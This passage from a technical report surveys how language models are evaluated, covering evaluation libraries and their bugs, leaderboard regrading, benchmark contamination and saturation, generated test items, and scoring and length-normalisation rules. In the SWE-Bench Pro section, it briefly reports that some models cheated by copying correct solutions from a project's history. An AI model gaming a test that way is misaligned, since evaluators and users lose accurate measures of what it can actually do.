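output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nA. {{choices[0]}}\nB. {{choices[1]}}\nC. {{choices[2]}}\nD. {{choices[3]}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: ["A", "B", "C", "D"]
doc_to_target: answer
metric_list:
  - metric: acc
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

In Inspect, the same quiz is a short Python program:

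```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.dataset import FieldSpec, json_dataset
from inspect_ai.scorer import choice
from inspect_ai.solver import multiple_choice

@task
def plant_quiz():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset(
            "quiz.json",
            FieldSpec(input="question",
                      choices="choices",
                      target="answer"),
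        ),
        solver=multiple_choice(),
        scorer=choice(),
    )
```

In both versions, the user specifies where the data is, what each field contains, and how to score the answers. The evaluator names the model when starting the run, so the model's name does not appear in either version.

The Harness file shows the prompt in the line that starts with `doc_to_text`. The Inspect program doesn't show it, because `multiple_choice()` uses a built-in template. The libraries also score answers differently. The Harness compares the probabilities of the four letters, so the model always gives a valid choice. With Inspect, the model writes a reply and the scorer looks for a letter in the format the template requested, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the format is different.

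Two laboratories could run this quiz on the same model, each using a well-regarded library with its standard settings, and publish different scores without either making a mistake. To make the tests match, the Harness user would have to switch to generation scoring, copy Inspect's template and add a filter to extract the letter. These changes take perhaps ten lines, but someone has to know they are needed. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar discrepancy, in which the Harness and another library, OpenCompass, gave different MMLU scores for one model because their prompts and scoring differed.

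### Where evaluation libraries fail

Zhao and colleagues' study of user-reported problems is the broadest evidence on what goes wrong with this software. They started with 45 libraries from a community-maintained list and added others by searching GitHub for 25 phrases, such as "evaluation library". They then collected all 19,638 issues (bug reports, questions and feature requests) that users had filed by 6 January 2026.

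Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 issues by hand, and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the rest. The team then dropped the issues that did not affect evaluation, which left 16,560. The team revised the model's instructions until its labels agreed closely with the human ones, reaching 89% agreement on causes. This figure may overstate the model's accuracy on the other issues if the team measured agreement on the same issues it used for the revisions. The two researchers initially agreed with each other on 78% of causes, so the shares below are approximate.

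| Main cause | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24.3% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 20.3% |
| Missing checks on inputs, outputs or the program's state | 17.2% |
| Code that runs but computes wrong results | 8.3% |
| Change or outage in outside software or services | 7.6% |
| Settings that are missing, badly chosen or ignored | 7.0% |
| Incompatible platform, software version or hardware | 5.2% |
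| Design that blocks a needed change | 3.3% |
| Components that disagree about data or formats | 3.0% |
| Misuse of memory, processors or connections | 2.9% |

Most issues are a nuisance but don't threaten anyone's conclusions. A user who can't find a feature or understand the manual loses a few hours, but knows that something is wrong.

The specifying stage produced the largest group of problems. In that stage, remote services caused 48.5% of the problems with preparing models, through failed logins, changed addresses and limits on the number of requests. Stored benchmark data caused 76.4% of the problems with preparing inputs. In one case, Harness users lost access to a dataset after its configuration changed on Hugging Face's site, although the Harness itself had not changed. Maintenance matters because outside changes like this can stop an unmaintained library from working even if its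 own code has no faults.

Wrong calculations account for 8.3% of the issues, or about 1,370 reports, and more than half of them occurred during scoring. The Harness once gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scores close to the maximum of 1.0 on every summarisation task in the LongBench benchmark. The metric, ROUGE-L, measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference text, so the model would have had to reproduce the references almost word for word to score that high. A user found the bug by comparing the output with published results.

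The Harness's version of BBQ, a test of social bias, had a subtler fault. Its code assumed that the answers meaning "unknown" were always in the same positions in a list. When somebody ran it on a dataset with a different layout, it misclassified over 8,000 answers without giving an error message.

This table doesn't show how often evaluation software gives wrong scores, because causes other than the one counted in the 8.3% can also corrupt a score. Zhao and colleagues classify the TriviaQA discrepancy as a format mismatch between components, one of the smallest categories. In another case, COMET, a library for grading translations, accepted a user's setting but silently applied a different formula.

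Issue counts also don't show which library is the most reliable. Libraries with more users get more reports, and a request for a new chart counts as much as a bug that makes a leaderboard wrong. A library may have very few issues because it is excellent or because hardly anyone uses it.

### The cost of sharing

When many groups use the same code, one fault can distort all their results. A clear example is the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, which ran on the Harness.

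One test on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard consisted of 1,324 hard mathematics problems. A model had to introduce its answer with "Final answer is" and finish with "I hope it is correct." If it used other words, the grading software often failed to find the answer and marked it wrong. The software could also find an answer and misjudge it, for instance by treating 0.333333 as different from 1/3. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face replaced the software in February 2025 and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models.

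On average, models had 61 more answers marked correct, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The gains were uneven because the old grader had penalised some families of models far more than others. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled. DeepSeek's almost tripled, because those models usually put the final answer in a box, a common convention in mathematics that the old software could not read. The top four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

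The leaderboard had another shared fault. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the software treated a colon as the end of the answer, which cut off the answers of models that wrote at length. When Weyaxi asked in *About GSM8K Scores* why some scores were rising, the maintainers replied that a bug had lowered the GSM8K scores of about 150 models and that they were rerunning the test.

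If each group had written its own script, each would have made its own errors, and those would have been harder to find. Because the code was shared, thousands of users had a reason to complain about the same grader, and the repair took three changed lines. Reaching everyone who has already quoted the old numbers is harder than fixing the code.

Scores from the old grader remain in the 2024 papers that quoted them, and the library's name alone is not enough to tell which grader produced a given score. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user who ran the latest Harness on AceMath-1.5B, a small mathematics model, could not match the leaderboard's figure and had to ask which commit and options Hugging Face had used.

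The leaderboard closed a month after the regrading. By then Hugging Face had evaluated more than 11,000 models since 2023, according to its *OpenEvals*, which now lists the leaderboard among archived projects. Announcing the closure on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw recommended several community leaderboards and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. One user objected that independent developers no longer had anywhere to compare their models with others. The objection is partly right. The suggested replacements include a ranking by human votes, a test of agents and a test of reward models (models that score other models' outputs for use in training). They are useful, but they don't compare thousands of small open models on one scale.

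### Why some developers use their own code

Liquid AI, which makes the LFM2 family of small models for phones and laptops, built a custom evaluation library because small models often give the right answer in an unexpected format. An ordinary parser (the code that extracts the answer) misses these answers. The company wrote a more tolerant parser that allows for how several model families, including its own and rivals such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, format their answers.

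The leaderboard's history supports this complaint. Hugging Face first noticed the fault in its grader because Qwen's scores were unusually low compared with the figures Qwen's developers had reported. In that case, the developers' figures were a better guide than the public ranking.

A tolerant parser is not always fairer, though. If a model's output goes straight into another program, a correct answer in the wrong format is useless, so a strict parser measures something the user needs. Tolerance can also be uneven. A developer knows the quirks of its own models best, so its parser may unintentionally recover more of their answers than of a competitor's.

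If the code stays private, outsiders can't rerun the test, try the parser on outputs from a model family it wasn't written for, or tell how much of an improvement over a public score comes from the parser. A developer could meet most of these objections by publishing the parser and the raw outputs, even if it kept the rest of its software private. Others could then grade the same outputs strictly and see how far the score falls.

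### How to choose

The kind of test an evaluator needs to run rules out most libraries. The Harness is the natural choice for log-likelihood scoring or a long list of academic benchmarks, while Inspect is better for testing agents, tools or code that might do damage. Only 28.1% of the libraries that Zhao and colleagues studied support agents that act over several steps.

An evaluator who wants to compare a new score with a published one should normally use the same version of the library that produced the published score, even if a better library exists. This is the best remaining reason to use HELM or PromptBench. If the old version no longer runs, it is safer to test both models again in a current library than to compare a new score with the old one.

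For work that will continue for years, maintenance matters more than the number of features. Recent releases and quick repairs when a dataset moves or a service changes are good signs. A promise of support is weak evidence, as PromptBench's users found. Knowing who maintains the library and whether their own work depends on it is more useful. The UK AI Security Institute runs many of its own evaluations on Inspect, so it has a reason to keep the software working, though government priorities can change.

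The library should also save the full prompts and outputs so that users can regrade them later. Preferably, it should report the uncertainty in its scores, which fewer than a quarter of the 57 do.

The library itself is worth testing before a full run. For closed chat models, EleutherAI recommends trying about ten items first and reading the outputs to check that the software extracts and scores the answers properly. The evaluator can then run a model whose score is already known and investigate any large difference from that score. Ten items would probably have revealed a grader that could not read a boxed answer, but not a fault like the one in BBQ, which appeared only when somebody changed the dataset. Anyone who alters a standard task should therefore grade a sample by hand and compare the results with the library's.

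## Choosing test questions

An evaluator can run a test flawlessly and still learn little if its questions are unrelated to the claim being tested. To avoid this, *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (cited earlier as NAAIMES), advises evaluators to write down, before running anything, why they are testing, what they are measuring and why the chosen questions measure it.

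### From a claim to a set of items

A company deciding whether to buy access to a model might want to know whether it can repair bugs in the company's software. The evaluator needs a checkable definition of this ability, which the Network calls the measurement construct. The definition might be that the model, given a bug report and the code, produces a change that fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. The evaluator should also state what the definition leaves out, such as designing new features. If the ability has parts, such as finding the fault and writing the fix, the evaluator should score them separately, because strength in one can hide weakness in the other.

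Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a multiple-choice quiz about Python is an easy but indirect way to test whether someone can fix bugs in large programs. Knowing Python helps, but many people who could pass the quiz couldn't fix such a bug. An evaluator who uses the quiz therefore needs separate evidence that its scores correlate with skill at fixing bugs. The Network warns that automatic grading can tempt evaluators to measure what a program can score instead of the ability they mean to test.

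A benchmark's questions are only a sample of the ability it tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A high score supports a claim about repairs to well-known public Python code, but it is weaker evidence for a company whose private software is in Java. Adding more tasks from the same 12 projects would reduce chance error but barely help that company, because a broader claim requires more varied tasks.

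The evaluator can then survey existing benchmarks, many of which come ready to run in libraries such as Inspect. For each candidate, the Network advises reading some of the items, checking that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and looking for a baseline such as human performance. Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether a score of 10% is poor or impressive.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), every model scored between 81% and 90% on four-choice questions about arguments, and human test-takers averaged 85%. The researchers concluded that this format was becoming less useful for telling models apart. But 18.3% of the problems in their evaluation were too hard for every model, and no model reached 40% on a subset they had picked for difficulty.

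Selecting only the hard items is an easy way to keep a benchmark useful for longer. But an item that every model fails may be broken rather than difficult, and filtering for failures retains both kinds.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

In a SWE-bench task, the model gets a report of a problem and the code as it was before programmers fixed it. It writes a change without seeing the tests that will grade it. The change has to pass all of those tests, some of which check that the problem is gone and others that the rest of the software still works.

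OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove unfair tasks from the original benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

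The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that it rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for more than the task described. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three bugs that programmers had fixed together.

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had struggled with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so the leading models had very little room left to improve.

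Models could also pass flawed tasks if they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, which involved the software Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months, although OpenAI does not establish that the model solved all of them from memory.

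To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to reproduce details of the description and the fix, including exact line numbers. This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to the models' scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

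The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open models. That is a fair reason to check the evidence. However, OpenAI's own model was also contaminated, and anyone can inspect the public tasks OpenAI cites.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported another audit, in which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space but the hidden test required two.

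The top score is suspicious given those figures. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, so a model could pass them with an incomplete fix. A model that passed all of these and every sound task would score only 75% to 77%, depending on whose labels one uses. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must also have passed some tasks with unfair tests or faulty descriptions, whether by luck, memory or cheating.

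The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had cheated by copying the correct solution from a project's history. In mid-June it replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents. With the new questions, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

Expert review before release did not prevent any of these problems, so evaluators need to keep checking questions after models have attempted them. The most informative questions to check are probably those that every strong model gets wrong and those that a model gets right when it shouldn't be able to.

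### How public libraries speed up the decline

A test question can be contaminated even if the training data doesn't contain an exact copy of it. In *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish exact duplicates from syntactic contamination, in which the training data contains the same question with different wording or punctuation. They acknowledge a debate about syntactic contamination, because it is hard to tell whether a model remembers a reworded question or works out the answer.

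A popular public library probably makes contamination more likely. People can easily find and download the items, and each new user may post examples, logs or solutions that later end up in training data. OpenAI says developers found contamination hard to avoid partly because SWE-bench Verified was widely used and discussed.

A library can also make a benchmark saturate sooner. When a test takes one command to run, a developer can run it on every trial version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. The score may then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure, even if none of the test questions enter the training data. This argument is plausible, but testing it would require comparing similar benchmarks inside and outside popular libraries.

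To keep a benchmark out of training data, its designers can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove the benchmark, but this depends on the developers' cooperation. They can also encrypt the items, which works until someone leaks the key. Withholding the answers is another option, but it forces everyone to rely on a central grader and makes errors harder to study.

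Writing new questions is expensive. GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written science questions, cost over $120,000, or about $270 per question. Many researchers have therefore tried to refresh old benchmarks by paraphrasing, translating or extending the questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, tested 20 such methods. They took ten models that showed no sign of contamination, deliberately trained copies of them on five benchmarks, and compared results question by question using two measures:

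- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result (right or wrong) before and after the update.
- Resistance is the share of updated questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original benchmark.

A model's average accuracy can stay the same even when an update to a test is bad. Suppose a model gets only questions 1 and 2 of five right on the old version, and only 4 and 5 right on the new one. Its accuracy is 40% both times. But only question 3 has the same result on both versions, so fidelity is 20%, and the new version may be testing something else.

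None of the 20 methods for altering questions resisted contamination significantly better on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged, and none did well on both measures. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a paraphrased benchmark is uncontaminated.

### Generating new items

Another approach is to have a program write new items for each test. In the PromptBench paper, Zhu and colleagues call this dynamic evaluation and use a method that some of the same researchers had introduced a few months earlier in *DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). *DyVal* writes the method as F(G(C)). C is a set of constraints, such as the permitted numbers and the size of the problem. G generates a random problem within those constraints, and F turns it into words.

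For reasoning tasks, the generator builds a graph in which each point holds a value or an operation. An arithmetic item might look like this:

```
E = D × C
├── D = A + B
│   ├── A = 3
│   └── B = 5
└── C = 2
```

The starting values, or leaves, are 3, 5 and 2. Depth is the number of levels (here three), and width is the number of branches below each operation (here two). The program describes the tree one point at a time: "A is 3. B is 5. C is 2. D is the sum of A and B. E is D multiplied by C. What is E?" It also works up the tree to compute the answer, (3 + 5) × 2 = 16, so nobody has to write an answer key. A full DyVal tree of this depth would have another operation in C's place, but works the same way. The evaluator can make the question harder by adding levels or branches, shuffling the sentences or inserting irrelevant ones.

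DyVal's designers calculated how unlikely it is that two items will be identical. For a tree of depth d and width w, with k possible operations and n possible leaf values, the number of different items is

k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1))

The first part counts the ways to choose the operations, and the second counts the ways to choose the leaves. The table shows the results for the four difficulty levels, with k = 6 and n = 10, along with the original accuracies for items that describe the leaves first.

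| Depth, width | Possible items | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 600 | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| 3, 2 | 2.16 million | 94.2% | 90.5% |
| 3, 3 | 1.3 trillion | 85.8% | 76.2% |
| 4, 2 | 28 trillion | 79.3% | 72.4% |

At the hardest level, a repeat is extremely unlikely. The paper puts the odds at about 1 in 10^15, but its formula gives 1 in 28 trillion. The easiest level has only 600 possible items, so a developer could train on all of them. A test of 500 random items, the size the researchers used, would contain only about 340 different ones.

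These accuracies are from June 2023 versions of the models. Current models would probably do well at all four levels, in which case the evaluator can increase the depth.

Zhu and colleagues also reported that three small models with impressive scores on existing benchmarks (phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B) scored zero on every DyVal task. They suggested that contamination or poor training data might be the reason. But several of the tasks had true-or-false answers, where guessing should score far above zero. The models had to put their answers inside triple angle brackets, so a more likely explanation for at least part of the result is that they failed to follow this format.

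Later work supports the idea that scores fall as generated problems grow. *DARG* (2024) represented the reasoning steps in GSM8K's school-level word problems as graphs, then made the graphs wider. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.2% on the original problems to 67.0% on the widest versions. In *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 97% to zero over ten difficulty levels of one graph problem. A range of difficulty levels delays saturation, because two models will usually score differently on at least one level. Longer problems also give a model more chances to make a mistake, so neither result shows that the models had memorised the easier items.

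*Neuro-Symbolic Data Generation for Math Reasoning* (2024) reused DyVal to generate arithmetic items at the same four levels and compare small models trained for mathematics. This is modest evidence that other research groups can use the method.

*Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) argues that the correctness of most dynamically generated questions is hard to verify. This objection is weak for DyVal's arithmetic questions, because a program computes the answers, but strong when a language model writes the questions. When DyVal's designers asked GPT-4 to turn (9 + 3) − √4 into a realistic story, it produced a muddled problem about stacking crates in a warehouse. They left such rewriting for future work.

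*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) raises the other objection, that DyVal's templates limit it to areas such as mathematics, logic and algorithms. This is the more serious problem for construct validity, because for most abilities people care about, such as repairing software or giving sound medical advice, nobody has a simple formula that produces realistic tasks with answers known to be correct.

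A new item guarantees only that the model hasn't memorised its answer. A developer can still train on the template that generates the items. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on DyVal items, its scores rose on all the tasks. It also improved on some existing benchmarks, so part of the gain was probably real skill.

### Keeping items fresh and results checkable

Publishing a benchmark's questions lets developers train on them, deliberately or not, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from rerunning the test or finding its mistakes. OpenAI could document the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them, and the same faults in a secret benchmark might have gone unnoticed for years.

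When a program generates the test, a number called the random seed determines its random choices, so the same seed and the same version of the code produce the same questions. An evaluator can keep the seed secret until the test is over and then publish it, which lets others regenerate every question. Using several seeds, as DyVal did with three, also makes it harder to pick one that happens to favour a particular model.

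Benchmark developers can release human-written questions after using them. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, keep adding questions that are newer than the models' training data. Readers can check the old questions, but scores are comparable only within one edition of the benchmark.

A trusted body can also hold the test questions and run the tests itself. On 27 July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme to do this. NIST (2026) describes a closed test environment with common data, metrics and scoring. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can volunteer models for testing on data they have never seen. Researchers can contribute datasets and tasks, and in return NIST tests leading models on them and shares the comparison. The first tests are for models that process images and text, and cover quantum science,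 genomics and public-safety video.

The programme tests all the models on the same hidden questions with the same scoring, which addresses both contamination and comparability. Readers have to trust NIST on the quality of the questions, though, and an outside group can't reproduce a result without access to them. The questions are also hard to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because those servers receive every question. The programme's terms have to ensure that nobody uses the data for training.

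NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases and warns against drawing broad conclusions from early results. With so few datasets and tasks, a good score doesn't predict performance across all real-world uses.

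## Fixing the prompt and the scoring rule

After choosing the questions, an evaluator still has to decide what text to put around each one and how to score the model's response as right or wrong. Both decisions are easy to overlook because a library has defaults for them. In 2023, a difference in defaults reversed the ranking of two leading open models.

### Three versions of MMLU

That year, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, scored much lower on MMLU than Meta's paper had reported. To find the cause, Hugging Face ran eight models through three programs for the same benchmark: the original code from the benchmark's designers, HELM, and the January 2023 version of the LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives these scores:

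| Model | HELM | Original code | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.636 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.584 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.471 | 0.470 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.351 | 0.342 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.278 | 0.254 | 0.350 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.275 | 0.269 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 7 or 8 points in HELM and the original code, but lost by 4 in the Harness. The gap between the best and worst models also narrowed, from 38 points with the original code to 19 with the Harness, because the strong models lost points and the weakest ones gained them. Hugging Face imagines a developer who trains a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B, gets 0.488 from the Harness, compares it with the published figure and wrongly concludes that the training has failed.

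The prompts were nearly the same. All three programs gave the model five worked examples, then the question, four lettered choices and the word "Answer:". The original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject, which the Harness left out. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question, and only the Harness put "Choices:" before the choices.

The scoring rules differed more:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token.
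- HELM had the model write an answer and checked whether it was the correct letter.
- The Harness computed the probability of each full answer, meaning the letter followed by its text, and took the highest.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) calls the first rule symbol scoring. The old Harness rule resembles what the paper calls hybrid scoring, in which the prompt lists lettered choices but the score comes from the text of the answers. In cloze scoring, the prompt doesn't list the choices.

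HELM and the original code used different scoring rules with almost the same prompt, and their scores never differed by more than 2.4 points. Comparing letters and generating them gave similar results here, probably because the five examples showed the models what an answer should look like.

The Harness is harder to diagnose because it differed in several ways. Its wording and scoring rule were different, and users in the leaderboard's discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* also pointed to a fault in how it split text into tokens, which hurt LLaMA models in particular. One of them estimated that a later version of the code would raise those models' scores by about 5 points on average. Hugging Face's experiment doesn't separate the effect of this fault from the effect of scoring full answers.

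Volunteers then changed the Harness to follow the original code. A user who ran the corrected version reported 63.7% for LLaMA-65B, in line with Meta's paper, and Hugging Face updated the leaderboard.

Agreement among the programs doesn't show that the rule they use is the best one. Hugging Face considered picking whichever implementation gave the highest average score, to bring out as much ability as possible. It thought this favoured the original code, but in its own table HELM's score is slightly higher, at 0.426 to 0.423. Hugging Face also worried that comparing only the four letters helps weak models too much, because it rules out every other response.

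### One item under each rule

Take a made-up item whose correct answer is A. After reading the prompt, the model gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Zygote" | 0.30 |
| A | 0.25 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 |

The remaining 0.10 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. ("Zygote" comes from Hugging Face's own illustration of a stray answer.)

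If the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, A ranks highest and the model scores a point. With generation scoring, the software picks the most probable token overall, so the model writes "Zygote" and gets the answer wrong. The first result is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether training has taught the model any biology. The second matters more to someone building a product, because customers would see what the model writes.

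Now suppose the evaluator scores full answers, and that B and D do badly on every measure:

| Answer | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 12 | −18 | −1.5 |
| C | 4 | −9 | −2.25 |

C has the higher total, −9 against −18, which means the model is about 8,100 times as likely to produce C's text as A's. Much of that difference is due to length, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, and A has eight more tokens. Dividing each total by its number of tokens puts A ahead, at −1.5 against −2.25.

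The same model has now got the same item right under two rules and wrong under two others.

### Correcting for length

Dividing by the number of tokens is one form of length normalisation. Biderman and colleagues set out the main options, for an answer a and a question q:

| Correction | Score for each answer |
|---|---|
| None | log P(a given q) |
| Per token | log P(a given q) ÷ number of tokens in a |
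| Per byte | log P(a given q) ÷ number of bytes in a |
| Mutual information | log P(a given q) − log P(a given no question) |

A byte is a unit of stored text, usually one letter in English. Models split words into tokens differently, so the same answer may have a different number of tokens in two models, but it has the same number of bytes in both. The Harness reports accuracy with the per-byte correction as `acc_norm`.

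The mutual-information correction measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. It helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase. A model may give "whirlpool bath" a low probability because people more often write "bathtub", and subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question corrects for this. In the made-up item, suppose A's text has a log-probability of −26 without the question and C's has −10. The question then raises A's log-probability by 8 and C's by only 1, so the correction selects A. The drawback is that the model has to score the answers a second time without the question.

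Every correction can go wrong. Averaging per token can favour a wrong answer that contains a long, familiar name, because the later words of the name are easy to predict from the first few. On yes-or-no questions, dividing by the number of letters gives "yes" an accidental advantage, since it has one more letter than "no". A model that gives "no" a probability of 0.52 and "yes" 0.47 answers "no" without the correction and "yes" with it.

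*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four corrections on ten benchmarks with 15 open models. For all 15, dividing by the number of characters worked best on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and mutual information worked best on the science questions of OpenBookQA. On MMLU the models split almost evenly between the two. *OLMES* then fixed one correction for each benchmark, so nobody can adjust the rule to favour their own model. Compared with picking the best correction for each model separately, this lowered scores by no more than 1.1 points on any benchmark.

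### The same problem in perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. The formula is

perplexity = exp(L ÷ N)

L is the loss, the sum of the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in the text, and N is the number of units of text. The result depends on whether N counts tokens, words or bytes. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give an example from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

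| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

In each row the loss is identical and only the divisor changes. The per-token figures come from the script published with GPTQ, a method for compressing models, and the per-word figures from the Harness. Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compression has damaged a model. If they tested a compressed Llama-2-7B with the Harness and compared the result with a published per-token score for the original, perplexity would appear to rise by at least 60% even if compression had done no harm.

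The choice of unit also changes the comparison between models. OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token, but only 40% higher per word. The figures imply that Llama splits the text into about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT into about 1.05. Because Llama's loss is averaged over more tokens, its per-token perplexity overstates its advantage in predicting the text.

Biderman and colleagues recommend measures that don't depend on how a model splits text. One is bits per byte, which is L ÷ (B × ln 2), where B is the length of the text in bytes. The Harness reports this along with perplexity per word and per byte.

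Even with the same unit, two programs can treat long documents differently. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so the Harness cuts a long document into separate windows. For a model with a limit of 2,048 tokens, a document of 4,500 tokens becomes two full windows and a short one. The first tokens of each window are hard to predict because the model can't use the text before them. Models that accept longer inputs need fewer windows, so they have fewer of these tokens to predict and get better scores.

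Overlapping windows reduce the problem. If each window moves forward by 512 tokens instead of 2,048, most tokens have plenty of text before them, but the test takes up to four times as much computing. The Harness keeps separate windows to avoid this extra computing.

### OLMES, a written standard

Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops open models, collected published scores on the harder part of ARC. Llama-2-13B's scores ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, it scored 59.4%, close to the newer Llama-3-8B's 60.2%. In Meta's own figures, it scored 67.6%, 11 points behind Llama-3-8B's 78.6%. Meta showed the models lettered choices, while the leaderboard left the choices out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. Both gave 25 worked examples, so both could describe the test as "25-shot ARC-Challenge".

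OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, is an attempt to settle how models are tested on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with a reason given for each choice. It fixes the wording of the prompt, the correction for answer length and the sample of questions. It also supplies the same five worked examples for every model, selected by hand so that the correct answer letters are well balanced.

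Most models treat "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space as different tokens. If the choices use one form and the answer uses the other, the model has to produce a different token from the one in the prompt. OLMES therefore puts a space before each letter in the list of choices.

The most important rule covers whether the prompt shows the answer choices. OLMES tests each model both ways and reports the better score. The eight weakest of the 15 models scored close to chance on ARC when they saw lettered choices, but did better than chance when they didn't. For the strongest, Llama-3-70B, showing the choices raised the score from 69.0% to 93.7%. Ai2's own OLMo-7B-0424 began to handle lettered MMLU questions only after training on about 400 billion tokens, so a developer who used only that format would have seen no progress until then.

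One weakness of this rule is that it can lead to comparisons between scores from two different tests. Under OLMES, Falcon-7B scores 49.7% on ARC when the prompt omits the answer choices, and Mistral-7B scores 78.6% when the prompt includes them. Some of the 29-point gap reflects Mistral's ability to use a list of choices, a real skill separate from scientific knowledge. Taking the better of two scores also raises results slightly, since each contains some chance error. The rule is sensible for measuring a model's best performance, but readers need to know which format produced each score, and OLMES marks this in its tables.

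Even careful groups disagree about details such as how to average MMLU scores. OLMES averages them by subject, while Biderman and colleagues consider an average over all items correct. OLMES covers only multiple-choice questions for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Its designers left chat models and free-form answers for later.

### HELM's attempt to test every model alike

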